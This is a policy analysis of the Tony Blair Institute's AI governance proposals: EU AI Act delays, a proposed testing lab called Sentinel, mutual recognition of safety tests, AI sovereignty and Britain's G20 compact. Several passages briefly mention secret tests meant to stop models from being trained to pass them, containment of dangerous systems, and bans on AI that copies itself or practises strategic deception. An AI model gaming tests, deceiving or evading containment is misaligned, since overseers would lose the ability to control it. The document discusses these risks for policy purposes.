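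None of these matches shows that the institute influenced the law. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, two days after the institute's paper, and industry had been lobbying for a delay for months. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council also justify postponing the duties on narrower grounds, citing late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. If the rest are not ready well before December 2027, companies will have a good case for more time.

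### The dispute over protection and competitiveness

Critics fault the simplification for doing either too little or too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, had already warned that deregulation could erode democratic oversight and Europe's credibility as a maker of global rules. Like the institute, though, she calls for more investment and digital infrastructure.

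The 16-month delay does weaken protection, because it gives developers more time to bring systems to market before the high-risk duties begin. The Act generally exempts systems already on sale by then, unless their design later changes significantly, and the amended law confirms that companies can keep selling new copies of them. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore escape the duties for years if its maker does not change the design significantly.

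The institute could reply that duties without standards would have protected very few people, because companies would not have known how to comply and many countries had no authority ready to check. That is a good argument for some delay. It is less clear that the delay had to apply to everyone, since some civil-society groups had suggested a temporary exemption for small companies only.

That suggestion appears in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, a white paper by Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), which is also the institute's source for saying that delay is popular. They interviewed companies and civil-society groups and held a workshop with 15 participants. Most companies wanted more time, but the white paper concludes that the Act "itself is not the main obstacle". The companies struggled most with how it overlaps with other EU laws. N26, a German bank, estimated that about 90 per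 cent of one assessment under the Act repeated what German banking rules already required. Makers of medical software feared that two laws would require the same steps in a different order.

The white paper also contains some of the best evidence for the institute's side. Some companies were avoiding high-risk systems even when it cost them business, and some customers were turning to large providers because they assumed large providers would be more compliant. If this is common, the Act may be strengthening the American companies that Europe wants to depend on less. But 15 interviews, many with German organisations, cannot show how common it is.

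The Act also cannot explain why Europe fell behind. The institute notes that Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google all predate many of the regulations that people blame, and that the Commission was already worried in 1993 that Europe was falling behind. It lists many other causes, including expensive electricity and a venture-capital market that is six to eight times larger in the United States. Its claim that regulation is "suffocating" the technology industry is much stronger than this account supports. The institute argues more convincingly that its reforms only work together, so cheaper energy and more capital would achieve less if companies still faced 27 interpretations of the same rules.

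That answer supports better European regulation more than it supports less regulation. Researchers at IE University in Spain similarly warn in *European Economic Growth in the Age of AI* that deregulation could leave companies with even more fragmented laws. The institute's own examples also count against a general retreat from precaution. Europe's regulators do not let an airliner carry passengers or a new medicine go on sale until someone has shown that it is safe enough, and the institute presents both industries as European successes.

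Hacker and colleagues agree with the institute that more of the rules should move to individual sectors, but they add a safeguard. Product sectors such as medical devices and machinery would have to update their own rules by a fixed date, for instance August 2028, or come back under the Act. The institute proposes no such safeguard, so a sector could leave the Act and never write adequate rules of its own.

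The white paper also identifies a problem that sector rules cannot easily solve. A small company that builds a high-risk system on another company's general-purpose model may need technical information from the model's developer to prove that it complies. The Act requires the original makers of AI systems to cooperate in this way, but not the developers of general-purpose models. The institute most wants small European companies to use AI with confidence, and to achieve that the EU may have to require more of the largest developers.

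## How the institute would coordinate states on frontier AI

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so British and European laws apply to them mainly through the products they sell in those markets. The institute has therefore looked for ways governments could act together as well. In 2023 it proposed an international laboratory that would become the core of a global regulator. In 2024 it and its co-authors called for governments to accept one another's safety tests. By January 2026 it was advising each country on how to secure its own access to frontier models.

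### Sentinel

Sentinel was the placeholder name for a national laboratory that would test advanced models and find ways to control them. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted Britain to open it immediately and let allies join later at no extra charge. Some of its funding would come from the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, which they thought had failed to keep Britain near the front of the field.

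Sentinel's scientists would design safety tests and keep some of them secret, so nobody could train a model to pass them. They would also develop ways to contain dangerous systems and look for kinds of AI that are easier to interpret, because companies were focusing too much on language models. Sentinel would tell member governments when superintelligent systems were likely to be less than two years away, and could "help coordinate a slowing-down of capabilities".

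The report does not explain how Sentinel would do this. Several companies would have to slow down at about the same time, and Sentinel would have no power to order them to. By July 2026 the institute had moved far from this idea and considered only what a country could do alone.

Sentinel's power over developers would have grown in stages. At first, companies could voluntarily share their models' code and other details. If enough countries agreed, the law could require them to share this information, and international legislation could make membership compulsory for companies above a certain size. Companies might also have to put their most capable models through Sentinel's tests before supplying them to member governments.

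This last measure is the most practical, because a government does not need a treaty to decide what it buys. But it would have limited reach, because a company whose model failed could give up its government contracts and still sell the model to everybody else or use it internally.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted the Sentinel laboratory to be led by a technical expert, perhaps the head of a frontier company's lab, and to be secure enough to stop dangerous models from leaking. As a guide to its funding, they used DeepMind's budget of about £1 billion a year before it merged with Google's other AI team. They thought it would be better not to fund Sentinel than to give it too little to matter globally.

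### The comparison with the atomic agency

By mid-2028, Sentinel was meant to handle regulation for an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. Governments declare what they hold, the inspectors verify it, and the agency can report violations to the UN Security Council.

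Uranium is much easier to inspect than AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and enriching it takes large industrial plants, whereas a finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. The closest equivalent to enrichment plants is the computing hardware that developers use for training. The 2023 report proposes that cloud companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute, much as banks identify customers to prevent money laundering.

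The comparison is also politically awkward. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges only countries without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspections. An AI agency would have to start by inspecting the United States and China, the countries best able to refuse.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues did not expect either country to accept inspectors at once, so they proposed starting with a loose, non-binding declaration of principles that every government could sign. They assumed that no government would want AI with uncontrollable risks, and noted that the Chinese Communist Party also wants controllable AI, though sometimes for very different reasons. An early agreement might commit all the nuclear powers to keeping humans in control of their nuclear weapons.

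The institute also wanted Britain to use its permanent seat on the Security Council to press for a UN framework or treaty on the most urgent dangers, including autonomous weapons and the use of AI in laboratories that handle the deadliest pathogens. The UN secretary-general was already proposing a Global Digital Compact, but the institute thought it covered too many less urgent subjects, such as internet access.

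Governments would also discuss which AI capabilities to ban worldwide. The candidates included AI that copies itself like a computer virus, practises strategic deception, or impersonates real people without permission. Macon-Cooney and colleagues thought that highly capable AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only assisting people, might also be too dangerous to develop. Companies now sell such agents to the public, so a ban would remove products that many people already use.

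### What Britain built instead

AISI is Britain's closest equivalent to Sentinel, although it grew out of a taskforce that ministers had launched before the report was published. Its £400 million budget to the end of the decade is less than £70 million a year, or about a fifteenth of DeepMind's former annual budget. By the standard the institute set in 2023, a lab with so little funding is hardly worth opening.

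Yet AISI's early access to the Mythos models suggests that the institute overestimated the cost of being globally relevant, perhaps because it took its figure from a company that builds frontier models, and building them costs more than testing them. But AISI belongs to one government and relies on companies' cooperation, so it has little of the regulatory authority that Sentinel would have had.

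### Accepting another country's tests

The joint paper that the Tony Blair Institute convened in September 2024 contains a more modest plan, based on mutual recognition. Britain would not need to repeat public-safety testing if a model or its developer had already been through it in another country that signed both the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. According to the paper, some medical regulators, including those of Britain and the United States, already have such procedures for medical devices.

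At Bletchley Park in 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious harm. Six months later, only the EU and ten countries signed the Seoul Declaration, and China was not among them. The proposed scheme requires states to have signed both declarations, which excludes China, though the paper does not discuss this.

Suppose a US government body tests whether an American developer's new model could help someone carry out a cyber-attack or make a biological weapon. If the developer then wanted to release the model in Britain, AISI would accept the American tests and would not need the access required to repeat them. If a company used the model in a diagnostic tool for hospitals, the British medicines regulator would still assess the tool, because mutual recognition would cover only public safety.

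If all eleven signatories of the Seoul Declaration ran their own tests, the developer might have to open its model to eleven authorities, and each would be another place from which a spy could steal it. Sharing one good test would reduce that risk and free scarce experts to study something else. The co-authors therefore wanted governments to justify any demand for deeper access, such as to a model's weights or training data.

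Mutual recognition works only if both countries trust the same methods. The co-authors therefore wanted the safety institutes to share their practices, standardise their tests, agree on risk thresholds and warn one another of dangers. They named some existing technical standards as a starting point but expected AISI to develop most of the standards for frontier AI.

Two years later, those methods are still immature. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. When a test may be wrong, a second team is useful because it may catch mistakes that every country would share if they all accepted the first result.

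Joint testing keeps some of the savings without relying on a single team. The British and American institutes published a joint test of an Anthropic model in November 2024, two months after the paper came out. But joint testing also depends on the American government. When AISI lost access to new models in September 2026, mutual recognition would have helped Britain only if American officials had been willing to share their results, which the paper's plan encourages but cannot guarantee.

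### Why did the institute separate research from regulation?

In 2023 Macon-Cooney and colleagues summed up their approach as "regulation is research; research is regulation". They argued that because even developers did not fully understand their models, regulators would need to work closely with researchers. In 2024 they wanted AISI to stay out of regulation, mainly to keep its position as a trusted technical body.

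The two plans overlap. The 2023 report also proposed a separate British regulator, which Sentinel would advise, and the 2024 paper proposed that AISI's findings inform whoever enforced the rules. The plans differ most over compulsion. Under the 2023 report, companies might eventually have had to join Sentinel and submit to its tests, and Sentinel would have supplied the regulatory function of an international body. The 2024 paper proposed neither of these for AISI.

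The paper explains why AISI should not regulate, but not why the earlier argument for combining the two jobs was no longer persuasive. Most of the co-authors were from outside the institute, so the paper is weak evidence that the institute itself had changed its mind. The paper also omits the UN framework, possibly because the co-authors were advising on a British bill.

### AI sovereignty

*Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, which the Tony Blair Institute published on 19 January 2026, uses "AI sovereignty" to mean a state's ability to make its own choices about AI, not to build everything itself. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent, and only 32 countries have any data centres designed for AI. In his foreword, Blair calls the wish to build everything at home understandable but wrong.

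The institute advises governments to decide, for each part of their AI supply, whether to control it, steer it or depend on others. Control means owning a system or having legal authority over it, which is expensive and makes sense only where losing the system would be intolerable. Steering means using regulation, standards and government purchasing to influence other people's systems. Where governments depend on foreign suppliers, the institute says they should negotiate the terms.

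Kenya, one of the better examples, has little computing power but plenty of geothermal energy, which attracted a $1 billion plan by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 to build a data-centre campus there. It still depends on foreign technology, but keeps its own rules on data protection. The Tony Blair Institute's accompanying press release, *AI isolationism “would be a mistake”* (2026), makes a similar point about the Nordic countries, whose cold climate makes data centres cheaper to run.

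The institute recommends that states secure access to frontier models through multi-year agreements with guaranteed computing power, stable prices, audit rights and a promise of uninterrupted service. Neighbouring countries could bargain as a bloc for lower prices and shared access. This is sensible advice for a small country that would otherwise negotiate alone with a large American company.

It offers much less on frontier safety. The institute mentions chemical and biological threats, and models with behaviour that their users cannot detect. It also wants countries to help set international norms. But none of its seven main recommendations is to test frontier models jointly or create an international regulator.

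The institute also warns that countries whose rules differ sharply from those of the major AI powers may lose access to frontier models. In 2023 it had imagined governments refusing to buy a model until Sentinel had tested it, but by 2026 it was more worried about governments being denied access.

That worry proved justified in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They did not return until 1 July. Lawfare later described the American arrangements as a de facto licensing system. A company's promise not to interrupt service does not bind the US government. The institute had at least foreseen the problem, since it cites export-control disputes as a reason to keep enough computing power at home to run essential services.

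Countries can also protect themselves by using models that anyone can download. The Tony Blair Institute argues in a separate paper that middle powers such as Britain and Japan can gain influence through open-source AI without building frontier models. Washington cannot easily withdraw a model that a country already runs on its own computers. For the same reason, nobody could withdraw it if a later test showed it was dangerous.

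Rivalry between the United States and China makes this bargaining harder. The United Arab Emirates obtained American frontier compute by accepting export controls and limits on working with China, while Singapore has tried to deal with both sides. If access usually requires a country to choose a side, each new deal may make it harder for that country to mediate between the two.

The January paper does not explain why the institute no longer proposes anything like Sentinel. It answers a different question and addresses leaders around the world, most of whose countries could never have hosted such a laboratory. But its main premise, that two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing capacity, is not a reason to reject an international agreement, since an agreement between those two would cover most of the frontier.

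### Britain's plan for the G20

Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that Andy Burnham wanted to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to broker a global agreement on AI. Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker".

On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), governments would agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check their work. The compact would also aim to keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

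Burnham was responding to a letter from AISI, which he read to a committee of MPs. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. Burnham added that the independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories, where they would have a better view of models that developers use internally and never sell.

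The plan resembles the institute's 2023 proposals more than its 2026 advice. It begins with principles that rival powers might all accept, and has a British laboratory draft the standards and offer help to other countries. The institute's January paper and July commentary predate the plan. Their emphasis on access suggests the institute would welcome common standards but be wary of any that delayed the release of new models.

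Burnham's approach differs from the 2023 report's in timing. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted Britain to start Sentinel and invite others to join, "rather than wait for buy-in", and said it could not delay regulation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. That gives every reluctant G20 member some influence over when Britain legislates.

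The United States is the most important reluctant member. The White House opposes global governance of AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026). The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), also lists China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as obstacles. The G20 works by consensus and cannot pass binding laws, so governments would have to enforce the compact themselves even if the summit succeeded.

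Other British politicians want something closer to the atomic agency. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, would propose Britain as the home of a global agency to prevent "reckless" AI development, according to *Ed Davey calls for AI ‘pause’ as Burnham inks US-UK tech deal* (Alencar, 2026). It would face the same problem as the agency the institute imagined, because it would need the United States and China to let it in.

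### What could break the deadlock?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. The think tank's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) says that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. Cooperation among middle powers alone would not meet Krasodomski's condition that the United States and China take part.

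These views are compatible if middle powers prepare an agreement that the two larger powers might adopt after a serious accident. Governments in a crisis tend to use whatever plan is ready. The institute has its own reason to want a plan ready, because it fears that an accident would lead to hasty bans like those it blames for the decline of nuclear power. In 2023 it also wanted countries to build consensus early so that they could adopt effective rules unusually quickly once somebody had found them.

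Middle powers could begin with the bargaining blocs that the institute already recommends. A bloc negotiating for computing power could also ask for safety-test results and prompt reports of incidents without needing a treaty. The institute's proposed agreements include audit rights, which it presents as a way to protect supply and strengthen a country's bargaining position. The same rights could also help the bloc check whether the models it is buying are safe.
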